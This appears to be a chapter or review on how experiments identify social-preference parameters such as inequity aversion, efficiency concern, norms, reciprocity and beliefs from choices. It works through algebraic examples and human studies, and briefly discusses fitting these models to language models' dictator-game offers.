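An experimenter has to infer motives from choices, and several motives may fit the same choices equally well. Economists say that data identify a model's parameters when only one set of values could have produced the observed choices. If several sets fit, repeating the same question will not narrow them down. The experimenter needs a different question, a separate measurement or an assumption.

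### An even split only sets a bound

Suppose a dictator gives away 50 of 100 units. In Fehr and Schmidt's linear formula, β could then be anything between 0.5 and 1. Agents with β = 0.51 and β = 0.95 would both give 50, even though the first would give up at most 0.51 units to shrink its lead by one unit and the second would give up as much as 0.95.

We can infer even less about α from the gift. Beyond an even split, each further unit given would lower the dictator's utility by 1 + 2α, which is a loss for any α of 0 or more. Estimating α requires a choice that can leave the agent with less than the other player. A responder in the ultimatum game who refuses 20% of the pie and accepts 30% has an α between 1/3 and 0.75, provided that inequity aversion is the only reason for the refusal.

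Gifts between 0 and 50 raise a different problem, because the linear formula explains them only if β is exactly 0.5. In one experiment that Fehr and Schmidt cite, about 60% of dictators gave such amounts. Fehr and Schmidt's remedy is to make the aversion to being ahead nonlinear, which takes at least one more parameter. Suppose a lead of *d* units lowers the agent's utility by β₁*d* + β₂*d*². A gift of 30 is then best whenever 2β₁ + 160β₂ = 1, so an agent with β₁ = 0 and β₂ = 0.00625 gives 30, and so does one with β₁ = 0.3 and β₂ = 0.0025. Changing the endowment doesn't distinguish them, since both keep a lead of 40 units whenever they have at least 40 to divide. Their choices differ if each unit given brings the recipient four. The agent with β₁ = 0.3 then gives 20 and equalises the payoffs, while the agent with β₁ = 0 gives 16.8 and keeps a lead of 16.

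### Changing the price of giving

Let each unit given become *m* units for the recipient. A dictator who gives *g* out of 100 is then ahead by 100 − (1 + *m*)*g*. Giving one more unit lowers the dictator's payoff by 1 and narrows the lead by 1 + *m*, so under linear inequity aversion utility changes by β(1 + *m*) − 1. The dictator therefore gives nothing if β is below 1/(1 + *m*), and gives 100/(1 + *m*), which equalises the payoffs, if β is above it.

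The critical value of β is 0.2 when *m* = 4, 0.5 when *m* = 1, and 0.8 when *m* = 0.25. The table shows the resulting gifts and the gifts under two fixed rules.

| Agent | Gift at *m* = 4 | Gift at *m* = 1 | Gift at *m* = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selfish | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| β = 0.3 | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| β = 0.6 | 20 | 50 | 0 |
| β = 0.9 | 20 | 50 | 80 |
| Rule: hand over half | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Rule: equalise payoffs | 20 | 50 | 80 |

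Intermediate prices narrow the range further. An agent that equalises payoffs at *m* = 1 but gives nothing at *m* = 2/3 has a β between 0.5 and 0.6.

The rule "hand over half" in this table produces the same gifts as an other-regarding preference for maximising the product of the two payoffs. An agent with that preference gives 50 at every price, because (100 − *g*)·*mg* is highest at *g* = 50 whatever *m* is. The preference is a limiting case of the CES function, with equal weights and *r* close to zero. No inequity-averse agent would give half at *m* = 4, because that leaves the dictator with 50 and the recipient with 200.

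Blanco et al. (2011) explain that Andreoni and Miller varied the cost of giving to test whether each subject's choices obeyed the axioms of revealed preference, and that most subjects passed. An agent following the rule "hand over half" would also pass, because it makes exactly the same choices as one that maximises the product of the two payoffs. Passing therefore shows that some utility function describes the agent's choices, but not that the agent considered what the recipient would get.

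Giving the recipient some money in advance distinguishes rule-following from these preferences. If the recipient already has 40 units and *m* = 1, the product-maximiser and an inequity-averse agent with β above 0.5 both give 30, which leaves each player with 70. A model following the rule still gives 50.

The rule "equalise payoffs" is much harder to distinguish from a preference, because an agent with a very high β makes the same choices. At *m* = 0.05 the critical value of β rises to about 0.95, so an agent with β = 0.9 keeps everything, while the rule requires a gift of about 95 units that leaves each player with fewer than five. At *m* = 0 the rule requires the dictator to destroy all 100 units. Fehr and Schmidt's agent would never do this, but only because they assume that β is below 1. An agent with β = 1.2 would follow the rule at every value of *m*, so choices can separate the rule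 from a preference only if we assume that no agent has a β above 1.

### Efficiency hidden inside inequity aversion

Suppose that an agent dislikes inequality and also values the total payoff, with a weight *e*:

*U* = *s* − α·max(*o* − *s*, 0) − β·max(*s* − *o*, 0) + *e*(*s* + *o*).

Agent A has *e* = α = β = 0.25. Agent B has no concern for efficiency, with *e* = 0, α = 0 and β = 1/3. If the agent gets 9 and the other player gets 3, A's utility is 9 − 1.5 + 3 = 10.5 and B's is 9 − 2 = 7. If the agent gets 4 and the other player gets 10, A's utility is 4 − 1.5 + 3.5 = 6 and B's is 4. A's utility is 1.5 times B's in both cases and for every other pair of payoffs, so the two agents make the same choice in any two-player allocation.

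The overlap arises because only two numbers matter for these choices, namely Charness and Rabin's weights on the other player's payoff when the agent is ahead (ρ) and behind (σ). The three parameters collapse into them:

ρ = (β + *e*)/(1 + 2*e*) and σ = (*e* − α)/(1 + 2*e*).

Both A and B have ρ = 1/3 and σ = 0. So does an agent with *e* = 1, α = 1 and β = 0, which doesn't mind being ahead. A positive estimate of β from two-player games may therefore reflect a concern for efficiency.

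Simple altruism raises the same problem. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts, 2026) describes social preferences with an altruism share and a single weight on the payoff gap, whether the agent is ahead or behind. In its formula, ρ is the altruism share plus the inequality weight, and σ is the share minus that weight. An agent with ρ = 0.4 and σ = −0.2 has an altruism share of 0.1 and an inequality weight of 0.3. In Fehr and Schmidt's formula, the same agent has β = 0.4, α = 0.2 and no altruism. The description a researcher reports depends on the formula, and no two-player allocation could show that either description is wrong.

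Adding a third player can separate A from B. The agent receives 5 units whatever it chooses, and its choice determines whether the other two players receive 5 each or one receives 4 and the other 9. With three players, each of Fehr and Schmidt's penalties is multiplied by one half.

| Agent | Utility if the others get 5 and 5 | Utility if the others get 4 and 9 | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 + 3.75 = 8.75 | 5 − 0.5 − 0.125 + 4.5 = 8.875 | 4 and 9 |
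| B | 5 | 5 − 0.167 = 4.833 | 5 and 5 |

A accepts some inequality in return for three more units in total. B gains nothing from the larger total and dislikes being one unit ahead.

The separation works only in combination with the two-player choices. With three-player games alone, an agent with *e* = 0, α = −1/7 and β = 3/7 would match A perfectly. *How not to extend models of inequality aversion* (Engelmann, 2012) gives the general result that adding an efficiency term to Fehr and Schmidt's model is equivalent to a simpler change that needs no extra parameter, unless the researcher considers games with different numbers of players together. Engelmann adds that the extended model then makes implausible predictions. One odd feature in A's case is that the β needed to match its choices rises from 1/3 with two players to 3/7 with three and about 0.71 with ten, although A's motives never change.

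A restriction on α can replace the two-player games. If α cannot be negative, a purely inequity-averse agent would never choose 4 for itself and 9 for the other player over 5 each, so that choice alone shows that something other than inequity aversion influenced it. Engelmann and Strobel found that efficiency strongly affected people's choices in three-person allocations, so the overlap matters in practice as well as in the algebra.

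### A flexible norm can imitate any preference

A norm-compliance model can fit even more patterns of choice. An inequity-averse dictator with β = 0.6 who can choose payoffs of (10, 0), (8, 2) or (5, 5) has utilities of 4, 4.4 and 5. A norm-follower with no concern for the recipient might have the utility function *s* + 6*N*(*a*). If the appropriateness ratings of the three actions are −1, −0.6 and 0, its utilities are 10 − 6 = 4, 8 − 3.6 = 4.4 and 5. Both agents assign the same utility to each option, so they prefer the same one, and even their mistakes would follow the same pattern.

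Nothing about those ratings looks contrived. They describe a society in which keeping everything is very inappropriate and an even split is acceptable. The same construction works for any preference over payoffs. If *W*(*a*) is the utility that some other-regarding agent gets from action *a*, a researcher can set

*N*(*a*) = [*W*(*a*) − *s*(*a*)]/γ

and the norm-follower will copy that agent exactly. Extra payoff variation doesn't help, because the researcher can choose new ratings for every new game. A norm explanation that leaves *N* free is therefore impossible to refute.

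Measuring *N* separately, by asking people how appropriate each action is, removes most of this freedom but may still not separate the two motives. In the example, each rating equals minus one tenth of the payoff gap. If an agent's utility is *s* − β × gap + γ*N*, then β and γ affect its choices only through β + γ/10, so β = 0.6 with γ = 0 fits exactly as well as β = 0.1 with γ = 5. To separate β from γ, the ratings have to vary in some way that the payoffs do not.

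That variation comes from an exclusion restriction, the assumption that some feature of the situation affects only one term of the utility function. Suppose an agent can give up some of its own payoff to bring another person *b* units. Its utility from helping is *wb* + γΔ*N* minus the amount it gives up, where *w* is its weight on the other person's payoff and Δ*N* is how much more appropriate helping is than refusing. The experimenter finds the most the agent will give up, then changes either the description of the situation or the benefit *b*.

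| Agent | *b* = 10, Δ*N* = 0.5 | New description: *b* = 10, Δ*N* = 1 | New benefit: *b* = 20, Δ*N* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altruist: *w* = 0.4, γ = 0 | 4 | 4 | 8 |
| Mixed: *w* = 0.2, γ = 4 | 4 | 6 | 6 |
| Norm-follower: *w* = 0, γ = 8 | 4 | 8 | 4 |

All three agents pay up to 4 in the original situation, but their limits differ after either change. The last column assumes that Δ*N* stays the same when the benefit doubles, though people may well consider refusing to help worse when the other person stands to gain 20. If doubling the benefit raised Δ*N* to 0.75, the norm-follower would pay up to 6, the same as the mixed agent in the table. The experimenter therefore has to measure the ratings again after changing the payoffs.

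Changing the description may change more than *N*. Calling the transfer a "donation" may make giving more appropriate, but it may also suggest that the recipient is poor. An altruist who cares more about poor people would then give more, and the researcher would mistake this for norm-following. Choice data cannot prove that a new description affects *N* alone. Researchers usually check by using several descriptions that move the ratings by different amounts and seeing whether one value of γ explains all the results.

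Reciprocity can also be attributed to the wrong parameter. Fehr and Schmidt say that their model does not explain why α and β are positive. A responder who punishes unkind proposers behaves as if they disliked being behind, so α may measure a response to intentions. The corresponding exclusion restriction holds the offer fixed and changes who made it, for instance by having a random device make it instead of the proposer.

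### Noise and the scale of utility

People and language models sometimes choose differently when they face the same options twice. The logit rule introduced earlier allows for this by adding a random amount to each option's utility. The agent picks the option with the highest *U* + τε, where τ is the size of the noise and each ε is drawn independently from the Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve with a longer right tail. With two options, the log odds of choosing the first are its utility minus the second's, divided by τ. The more utility a mistake would lose, the less often the agent makes it.

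If one option is better by 2 units of utility and the noise τ is 1, the agent chooses it 88% of the time, the same as if the difference were 4 and τ were 2. Multiplying every utility and the noise by the same number leaves the choice probabilities unchanged, so choices alone cannot separate the scale of utility from the amount of noise.

Researchers fix the scale of the weights by convention, and ignoring the convention leads to mistakes. Suppose they set the noise to 1 for two language models. One has a weight of 0.5 on its own payoff and 0.2 on the other player's, while the other has weights of 2 and 0.8. Both models value a unit for the other player at 0.4 of a unit for themselves. The second model's weights are larger only because its choices are less noisy, so it would be wrong to conclude that it is four times as altruistic. Abels and colleagues avoid this mistake by scaling the weights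 on money, equality and the environment so that their absolute values sum to 1. Other researchers fix the weight on the agent's own money at 1.

Even with such a convention, one kind of choice may not be enough. If a dictator chooses between (10, 0) and (5, 5), sharing changes utility by 10β − 5. If the dictator shares 88% of the time, (10β − 5)/τ must be 2, and each row of the table satisfies that condition. The last column adds a choice at *m* = 0.25, where the dictator must give up 8 units to equalise payoffs at (2, 2).

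| β | τ | Chooses (5, 5) over (10, 0) | Chooses (2, 2) over (10, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.5 | 88% | 2% |
| 0.7 | 1 | 88% | 27% |
| 0.9 | 2 | 88% | 62% |

Cook and colleagues ran into this problem when they fitted α, β and τ to language models' offers in a dictator game. The two payoffs in such a game add up to a constant, so the gap between them changes by a fixed multiple of any change in the dictator's payoff. In the notation used here, their likelihood therefore depends only on (2β − 1)/τ and (1 + 2α)/τ. If the data put these at 2 and 10, then β = 0.75, α = 0.75 and τ = 0.25 match these values exactly, but so do β = 0.8, α = 1 and τ = 0.3, and β = 0.9, α = 1.5 and τ = 0.4. These offers can show whether β is above or below one half, but they cannot identify all three parameters separately. Varying how much the recipient gains for each unit the dictator gives up would have fixed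 this.

We can learn even less from a model that never varies its answer. Google's Gemma 3 offered nothing every time, so Cook and colleagues could not estimate its parameters. They suspected that its inequality aversion was quite low. But a β of 0.45 would also produce zeros every time if the noise were small enough, so the offers show only that β is below 0.5. Likewise, if a model always gives half, we can conclude only that its β is above 0.5. Changing the price of giving until the model switches its answer can tighten either bound, but repeating the same question cannot.

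The logit rule is an assumption. Abels and colleagues also allow for lapses, in which the agent ignores the payoffs and picks an option at random. Suppose an agent picks the better of two options 95% of the time. It may be following the logit rule with a utility difference of 2.94τ, or it may have no logit noise and lapse in one choice out of ten. A choice with a larger utility difference would help separate these explanations, because logit errors would become rarer while lapses would continue at the same rate. Abels and colleagues estimate preferences and several kinds of imperfect choice together, but they acknowledge that this does not uniquely separate them.

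### Beliefs about the other player

In a strategic game the best action depends on what the agent expects the other player to do, so the researcher has to infer both preferences and beliefs from the same choices. *Measuring Expectations* (Manski, 2004) uses an ultimatum game to show how this inference can fail. Some proposers care only about their own payoff, while others are fair-minded and maximise the product of the two payoffs. Each proposer also holds one of three beliefs about how the chance of acceptance depends on the offer. With 100 units to divide, their best offers are as follows.

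| Believed chance of acceptance | Selfish proposer offers | Fair-minded proposer offers |
|---|---|---|
| Rises from 50% for an offer of 0 to 100% for an offer of 50 | 25 | 50 |
| Rises from 0% for an offer of 0 to 100% for an offer of 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Rises from 0% for an offer of 0 to 100% for an offer of 100 | 50 | 66.7 |

If the selfish proposer in the bottom row offers *c*, the offer has a *c*% chance of acceptance and leaves the proposer 100 − *c*. The expected payoff is therefore (100 − *c*)*c*/100, which is highest at *c* = 50. Four of the six types offer an even split, and two of those four are completely selfish. Experimental economists had commonly read even offers as evidence of a taste for fairness, but Manski points out that such offers do not reveal preferences.

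The standard solution is to assume rational expectations, meaning that proposers know the true acceptance rates. Manski finds this implausible as a general assumption, because people trying to learn these rates face the same inference problems as the economists who study them. He recommends asking people for their expectations as probabilities and combining the answers with data on their choices.

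Bellemare, Kröger and van Soest (2008), in *Measuring Inequity Aversion in a Heterogeneous Population*, measured both choices and beliefs in a sample of the Dutch public. They had 377 proposers divide 10 euros, then asked them how many people out of 100 would accept each of the eight possible offers. They asked this after the decision so that the question could not influence the offer. The proposers' answers differed substantially from the real acceptance rates. A structural model that used the stated beliefs predicted offers much better than one that assumed rational expectations. It also predicted the distribution of gifts very closely in a separate dictator game, which the researchers had left out of the estimation.

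Their results also show why a researcher can't assign everyone the average belief. Proposers who were more optimistic about acceptance tended to be less averse to being behind, and a model that ignored this correlation would attribute part of the effect of beliefs to preferences, or the reverse.

Researchers who have not measured beliefs can restrict them instead. Castillo, Cross and Freer do this for a family of simple bargaining games, placing limited restrictions on preferences and beliefs so that proposers' choices can still contradict the theory. A third approach is to tell the agent what the other player will do. In Abels and colleagues' games, each language model plays against a scripted partner, and the prompt states the partner's rule, such as copying the model's previous move. The results may not carry over to partners whose behaviour the model has to guess, and Abels and colleagues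 warn that a model's wrong expectations about such partners could be mistaken for preferences.

Beliefs can still affect an agent's choice after the other player's move is removed. In Bénabou and Tirole's function, the probability of being seen multiplies the agent's concern for its image. An agent that puts this probability at 10% and has an image weight of 10 behaves like one that puts it at 50% and has a weight of 2. In Dufwenberg and Kirchsteiger's function, the weight on reciprocity multiplies the kindness the agent believes it has received, so a weight of 0.2 with a believed kindness of 4 has the same effect as a weight of 0.4 with a believed kindness of 2. To estimate either weight, an experimenter has to measure or control the belief, for example by telling the agent exactly who will see its choice and what the other player knew when acting.

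## Human experiments that separate the motives

Economists have dealt with these ambiguities mainly by changing one thing at a time. Some experiments change the payoffs and nothing else, which shows how much people care about outcomes. Others keep the payoffs fixed and change who made an offer, who will learn of a choice, or what else the person could have done. More recently, researchers have also measured norms directly to compare norms and payoffs as explanations of the same choices.

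### Changing what a gift costs

Andreoni and Miller gave 176 economics students a series of dictator games in which the price of giving varied. Students had 40 to 100 tokens to divide in each game, and a token could be worth a different number of points to each player. In one game, the student had 60 tokens, worth 1 point each if kept and 2 if passed on, and another game reversed these values. Each student played at least eight such games, and each point was worth 10 cents.

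The aim was to test whether any sensible utility function over the two payoffs could have produced a student's choices, using the generalized axiom of revealed preference (GARP). If someone chooses A when they could have afforded B, they reveal that they like A at least as much as B. These comparisons can form a chain, from A to B, from B to C and so on. A person violates GARP if they choose the last item in such a chain when the first would have cost less than their full budget.

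Suppose a student chooses (50, 20) in the first game and (20, 50) in the second, where the first number is her points and the second is the recipient's. In the first game she could have chosen (20, 80), which gives the recipient more than (20, 50) and her the same. She chose (50, 20) instead, so she must prefer it to (20, 50). But in the second game she could have chosen (80, 20), which gives her more than (50, 20) and the recipient the same. She chose (20, 50) instead, so she must prefer it to (50, 20). These preferences contradict each other, so no utility function that rises with both payoffs can explain both choices.

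Only 18 of the 176 students violated any of the revealed-preference axioms, and only three did so seriously. Students were unlikely to pass this test by luck, since simulated students who chose at random violated the axioms 78% of the time with eight budgets and 95% of the time with the eleven budgets that one group faced.

Each student chose consistently, but their preferences differed. About 23% kept everything at every price, 14% always equalised the payoffs, and 6% gave the tokens to whoever would gain more from them. Andreoni and Miller assigned the remaining students to the nearest of these patterns. Across the whole sample, 47% were then classed as selfish or nearly so, 30% as leaning towards equality and 22% as leaning towards the largest total. Inequity aversion and efficiency concern therefore both exist, but mostly in different people.

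People also respond to prices less smoothly than this suggests. *Insensitivity to Prices in a Dictator Game* links violations of GARP to extreme prices and shows that making the prices less extreme removes most subjects' violations. Someone who follows a rule of thumb and largely ignores the price could make these mistakes.

The 34 students in the group with eleven budgets also took a test of whether people will pay to make a richer person poorer. The split of tokens was fixed, and the student chose how much each token was worth, from 0 to 10 cents. If the student held 10 tokens and the other person held 130, choosing a lower value narrowed the gap but cost both of them money. Eight students chose less than 10 cents at least once, mostly when they were behind, and only one ever chose zero. The other person had done nothing to provoke them, so reciprocity can't explain the reductions.

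### Equality against the total

A responder who refuses a low offer in the ultimatum game both reduces inequality and punishes the proposer. Charness and Rabin argued that this overlap had made inequity aversion look more important than it was. They designed 29 short games to separate the motives and ran them with 467 participants in Barcelona and Berkeley. In the games below, only one person chose, so the chooser had nothing to reciprocate. The chooser's payoff is listed first.

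| First option | Second option | Share choosing the second |
|---|---|---|
| 400, 400 | 400, 750 | 69% |
| 400, 400 | 375, 750 | 48% and 50% (two groups) |
| 200, 800 | 0, 0 | 0% |
| 600, 300 | 500, 700 | 33% |
| 700, 200 | 600, 600 | 73% |

In the first row, choosers could make the payoffs equal at no cost to themselves, and fewer than a third did. In the second, about half gave up 25 units so that the other player would end up with twice as much as they did, which inequity aversion can't explain. In each of the last two rows, the chooser could give up 100 units so that the other player gained 400, but in the fourth row this left the chooser with less than the other player. Charness and Rabin fitted their utility function to all the second movers' choices and estimated a weight of about 0.42 on a poorer player's payoff and close to zero on a richer player's.

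The third row resembles a low ultimatum offer with the proposer's decision removed. None of the 36 people destroyed the money, which suggests that responders who refuse such offers are mainly punishing the proposer. But even when another player had first passed up a fairer division, only about 10% destroyed the money, which makes the comparison less decisive.

*Inequality Aversion, Efficiency, and Maximin Preferences in Simple Distribution Experiments* (Engelmann and Strobel, 2004) added a third person. The experimenters recruited 586 students from introductory economics lectures in Berlin, and each student made one choice among three allocations. In the games below, the chooser's own payoff was the same in all three allocations, which removed self-interest as a motive. About 30 students played each game, and payoffs were in German marks.

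| Chooser's payoff | Others' payoffs in options A, B and C | Chose A | Chose B | Chose C | Fehr and Schmidt predict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 14 and 5; 11 and 6; 8 and 7 | 60% | 7% | 33% | C |
| 12 | 11 and 2; 8 and 3; 5 and 4 | 27% | 20% | 53% | A |
| 8 | 16 and 5; 13 and 3; 10 and 1 | 70% | 27% | 3% | C |

In every game, inequity aversion predicted the choice that only a minority of students made. Most students chose the largest total in the first and third games. In the second, most accepted a smaller total to help the poorest person, a motive economists call maximin because it maximises the minimum payoff. Engelmann and Strobel concluded that efficiency, maximin and self-interest together could explain most of their data.

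Their subjects were studying economics, though, which affected their choices. Fehr, Naef and Schmidt (2005), in *The Role of Equality and Efficiency in Social Preferences*, repeated the first of these games with several groups. Among economics and business students in Munich, 58% chose the largest total and 28% the most equal allocation. Among other Munich students, the figures were 25% and 54%. A mixed group in Zurich, made up of law and medical students and bank employees without degrees, made choices similar to those of the non-economists in Munich. Women favoured equality somewhat more than men, but political views made almost no difference.

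Their reply restored inequity aversion as a common motive. It also made the efficiency result harder to interpret, because economics students learn in their first semester that efficiency is desirable. The students may have chosen economics because they already valued the total payoff, or they may have learned that maximising it is the right answer in this kind of exercise, and both would lead to the same choices.

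### How stable are the weights?

If people have other-regarding preferences, the weights they place on others' payoffs should persist over time and predict new choices. Bruhin, Fehr and Schunk (2018), in *The Many Faces of Human Sociality*, tested 174 students in Zurich twice, three months apart. Each session contained 39 dictator games with different prices of giving and 78 games that added a prior move by the other player. In one of these 78 games, the other player gave up an allocation of 550 for the subject and 530 for themselves. The subject then chose between 1,050 with 270 for the other player, and 690 with 390. Comparing this choice with the same choice in a plain dictator game measures reciprocity.

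Bruhin and colleagues used a statistical method that looks for a small number of types and estimates each type's weights from the data. Three types emerged:

- Strong altruists, about 40% of the sample, would pay 86 cents to give a poorer person a dollar and 19 cents to give one to a richer person.
- Moderate altruists, about 50%, would pay 15 cents and 7 cents.
- The remaining 10% would pay 78 cents to take a dollar away from someone richer, and were otherwise selfish.

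No purely selfish type appeared. Reciprocity mattered less than the distribution of payoffs. The average subject would pay 33 cents to give a poorer person a dollar, and at most 50 cents if that person had been kind. The types were stable over the three months, and they helped predict what the same people did in trust games and in games with rewards and punishments. Under the estimated model, the third type had no reason to return a trustor's money, but often did so when it was fairly cheap. A norm of repaying trust could explain this, although the experiment did not test for one.

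Students again did not represent the general population well. *The Fundamental Properties, Stability and Predictive Power of Distributional Preferences* (Fehr, Epper and Senn, 2023) studied 1,731 people in broadly representative samples of French- and German-speaking Switzerland. In each of four data sets, the largest group disliked inequality whether they were ahead or behind (45% to 53%), followed by altruists (30% to 42%) and mostly selfish people (10% to 24%). A model with these three types correctly predicted 67% to 73% of held-out choices, about as well as a model with separate weights for each person.

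The average weights also vary with the method. *Meta-Analysis of Distributional Preferences Estimates* (Nunnari and Pozzi, 2022) combined 289 estimates of Fehr and Schmidt's parameters from 40 articles. The mean α was 0.467, with a 95% interval from 0.302 to 0.642, and the mean β was 0.331. A person with these values would pay up to 49 cents to give a poorer person a dollar, compared with 73 cents under Charness and Rabin's estimate and 33 cents for Bruhin and colleagues' average subject. The estimates disagree more sharply when the chooser is behind. The mean α implies paying up to 32 cents to take a dollar from someone richer, whereas Charness and Rabin's subjects were on average close to indifferent. Nunnari and Pozzi reported in a draft from earlier that year that the estimates depend on the experimental task and on who takes part.

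Predicting across different games is harder still. In *A Within-Subject Analysis of Other-Regarding Preferences* (2011), Mariana Blanco, Dirk Engelmann and Hans-Theo Normann had the same people play an ultimatum game, a modified dictator game, a public goods game and a sequential prisoner's dilemma. They estimated each person's α from the ultimatum game and β from the dictator game, then tried to predict the other choices. Inequity aversion described the group's behavior reasonably well, but individuals' parameters predicted their own choices much less well. Beliefs may explain part of the difference from Bruhin and colleagues' more encouraging result, since choices in a public goods game depend on what a player expects the others to do.

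In *Experimental Economics: Where Next?* (2010), Ken Binmore and Avner Shaked argued that Fehr and Schmidt had chosen a distribution of α and β to suit the evidence, had not held it fixed in later work, and had claimed successes that were not real predictions. Fehr and Schmidt rejected this in a published reply, saying that they had used their parameters consistently and that a rough calibration was enough to explain why the same people can look fair in one setting and selfish in another.

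The Swiss study of 1,731 people partly meets Binmore and Shaked's demand for real predictions, because it estimated the model's parameters from one set of choices and tested them on another. However, both sets consisted of similar allocation tasks, and the model still does worst on the harder test of predicting choices across different games.

### Who caused the outcome

If people are reciprocal, they will treat the same payoffs differently depending on how they came about. James Cox (2004), in *How to Identify Trust and Reciprocity*, applied this to the trust game with three groups. The first played the ordinary game, in which each player had $10 and the experimenter tripled whatever the trustor sent. In the second, the trustee could not send anything back, so the trustor could not profit by sending money. In the third, trustees started with the payoffs that trustors in the first group had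 created, but knew that no trustor had chosen to send them anything.

Trustors sent $5.97 on average in the ordinary game and $3.63 when trustees could not send anything back. Trustees returned $4.94 in the ordinary game and $2.06 when nobody had trusted them. So roughly three fifths of what trustors sent did not depend on hope of profit, and roughly two fifths of what trustees returned did not depend on gratitude. Engelmann and Strobel attribute much of what the trustors sent to efficiency, because each dollar sent became three.

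Starting payoffs also affect sharing in the trust game. *Guilt and Fairness* (Stringhi, 2026) doubled the trustor's initial allocation in a game where trustees could either share or keep the proceeds. Sharing fell from 44.1% to 20.3%, as inequity aversion predicts, since the trustor was now better off. But trustees also believed that trustors expected less of them, so those who share to avoid disappointing the trustor would have shared less even if they didn't care about inequity.

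Charness and Rabin found much less gratitude than Cox did. Their participants chose between 400 for each player and 375 for themselves with 750 for the other player. About half chose to sacrifice the 25 when the other player had made no earlier move, but only 38% or 39% did when that player had given up a large payoff to offer them the choice. Unkindness had a much stronger effect. When the other player had passed up 550 for each of them, only 7% in Barcelona and 18% in Berkeley made the sacrifice. Charness and Rabin call this "concern withdrawal" because people stop helping someone who has behaved selfishly, without necessarily paying to hurt them.

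Sally Blount (1995), in *When Social Outcomes Aren't Fair*, asked responders in the ultimatum game for the smallest share of $10 that they would accept. The average was $2.91 when the offer came from a proposer who would keep the rest, and $1.20 when it came from a random device. A low offer leaves the responder just as far behind in either case, so a dislike of inequality can't explain the difference.

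In *On the Nature of Fair Behavior* (2003), Armin Falk, Ernst Fehr and Urs Fischbacher kept the offer at 2 out of 10 and varied what else the proposer could have offered. Responders refused it 44% of the time when the proposer could have offered 5, but only 9% of the time when the alternative was to offer nothing. Intention-based models predict this difference, which payoff-only models rule out. When the proposer had no alternative, 18% still refused, and inequity aversion is a natural explanation.

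In *Testing Theories of Fairness* (2008), the same three economists combined kind and unkind acts in one game. The first player could give the second some points, which the experimenter tripled, or take some away. The second player could then pay to reward or punish the first. In some pairs the first player chose the move, and in others dice determined it, with probabilities based on how people had moved in an earlier experiment. Rewards and punishments were much weaker when dice determined the move. About 30% of second players in those pairs ignored the move and kept their money, while none did so when a person had chosen. Many others still rewarded or punished the first player after a roll of the dice, which shows that outcomes matter to them even when nobody is responsible.

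### Who will know, and what else was possible

In most dictator games, the recipient doesn't know who the dictator is, but the experimenter can often see what each dictator gave. Double-blind procedures hide this from the experimenter too. Andreoni and Miller note that two double-blind experiments found average gifts of 9% and 15%, compared with 23% in their own games when the recipient gained exactly what the dictator gave up. Concern for reputation therefore seems to account for part of ordinary giving, though double-blind instructions may also change what people think the experiment is about.

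In *Exploiting Moral Wiggle Room*, Jason Dana, Roberto Weber and Jason Kuang (2007) let people avoid learning the consequences of their choice. A dictator could take $6 and leave the recipient $1, or take $5 and leave $5. When the payoffs were visible, 74% chose the equal split. In another version, the dictator still got $6 or $5 but did not know which option was better for the recipient. Clicking a button would reveal this at no cost, but about 44% did not click. Among dictators whose hidden payoffs were the same as in the visible version, only 38% chose the equal split. Someone who cared mainly about the recipient's payoff would have clicked, so many dictators seem to give because being knowingly unfair would be uncomfortable.

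Some people will pay to avoid the choice. Dana, Daylian Cain and Robyn Dawes (2006) offered dictators with $10 the option of leaving with $9, in which case the recipient would never hear about the game. Of the 40 dictators in their first study, 11 left. No utility function that rises with the dictator's own payoff and depends only on the two payoffs can explain this, because a dictator who stayed could have kept all $10. When recipients would not learn of the game even if the dictator stayed, only one dictator in 24 paid to leave. Dictators in the first study evidently left because of what the recipient would know or expect if they stayed. Capraro and colleagues cite a similar result from Edward Lazear, Ulrike Malmendier and Roberto Weber (2012), in which some people who shared when they had to play chose not to play when they could leave with the full amount.

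Andreoni and Bernheim tested their prediction about hidden responsibility with dictators who had $20. A device sometimes overrode the dictator's decision and set the gift at zero, with a probability that everyone knew. As this probability rose, fewer dictators gave exactly half and more gave nothing. When the device set the gift at $1 instead, gifts bunched at $1 rather than zero. A dictator who only wanted money would have kept the extra dollar, so the move from zero to $1 is good evidence of concern for appearances.

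John List (2007) ran one of the experiments mentioned earlier in which dictators could also take money. In his control condition, dictators had $10 and recipients $5, and dictators could give up to $5. About 70% gave something, most often $2.50. When dictators could also take $1 from the recipient, the most common choice was to give nothing, although only 20% took the dollar. Nicholas Bardsley found a similar shift in *Altruism or Artefact?* (2008). He suspected that participants infer an experiment's purpose from the choices it offers. If every option is a gift of some size, they may conclude that they ought to give.

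### Measuring the norm

Krupka and Weber's explanation of results like List's depends on measuring appropriateness separately from choices. They describe a game to people who are not playing it and ask them to rate each possible action on a four-point scale, from very socially inappropriate to very socially appropriate. A rater earns a bonus if their answer for a randomly chosen action matches the most common answer in the room, which gives raters a reason to report the shared view instead of their own.

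They compared an ordinary dictator game with one in which each player began with half the money and the dictator could give or take. The possible final payoffs were identical. Raters considered it worse to end up with everything when that meant taking the other person's half, and dictators left recipients more in that version. The ratings therefore predicted a difference that the payoffs alone could not. Capraro and colleagues point out that several other experiments found no effect of presenting the game as taking, so this result is less secure than the method of using ratings to predict behaviour.

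Changes in wording have produced firmer results. Capraro and David Rand (2018) used the trade-off game mentioned earlier, in which one person chooses between equality and a larger total for themselves and two others. The labels "fair" and "generous" pushed people towards different options, and those who picked the option with the moral label, whichever it was, tended to be more generous or cooperative in a later game. This is hard to explain if cooperation comes from a fixed taste for equality or efficiency. In a dictator game that Capraro and colleagues describe, people gave less when the generous action was to "boost" the recipient than when it was to "donate", although the payoffs were the same.

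Uri Gneezy's experiment on truth-telling (2005) also held payoffs fixed. One player knew which of two divisions of money was better for the other player and could gain by lying about it. Many told the truth even though it earned them less. People who chose between the same divisions directly, with no message to send, behaved differently, so the players who sent messages were responding to the lie as well as to the money it would bring.

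In *Norms Make Preferences Social* (2016), Kimbrough and Vostroknutov used a rule-following task in which participants guided a figure past a series of traffic lights on a screen. Participants were told to wait at each red light, but waiting cost them money and nobody checked. Those who waited longest later gave more in dictator games and returned more in trust games. In public goods games, groups of rule-followers kept up their contributions while contributions in other groups declined. These results support their prediction, though a general wish to please the experimenter could also explain them.

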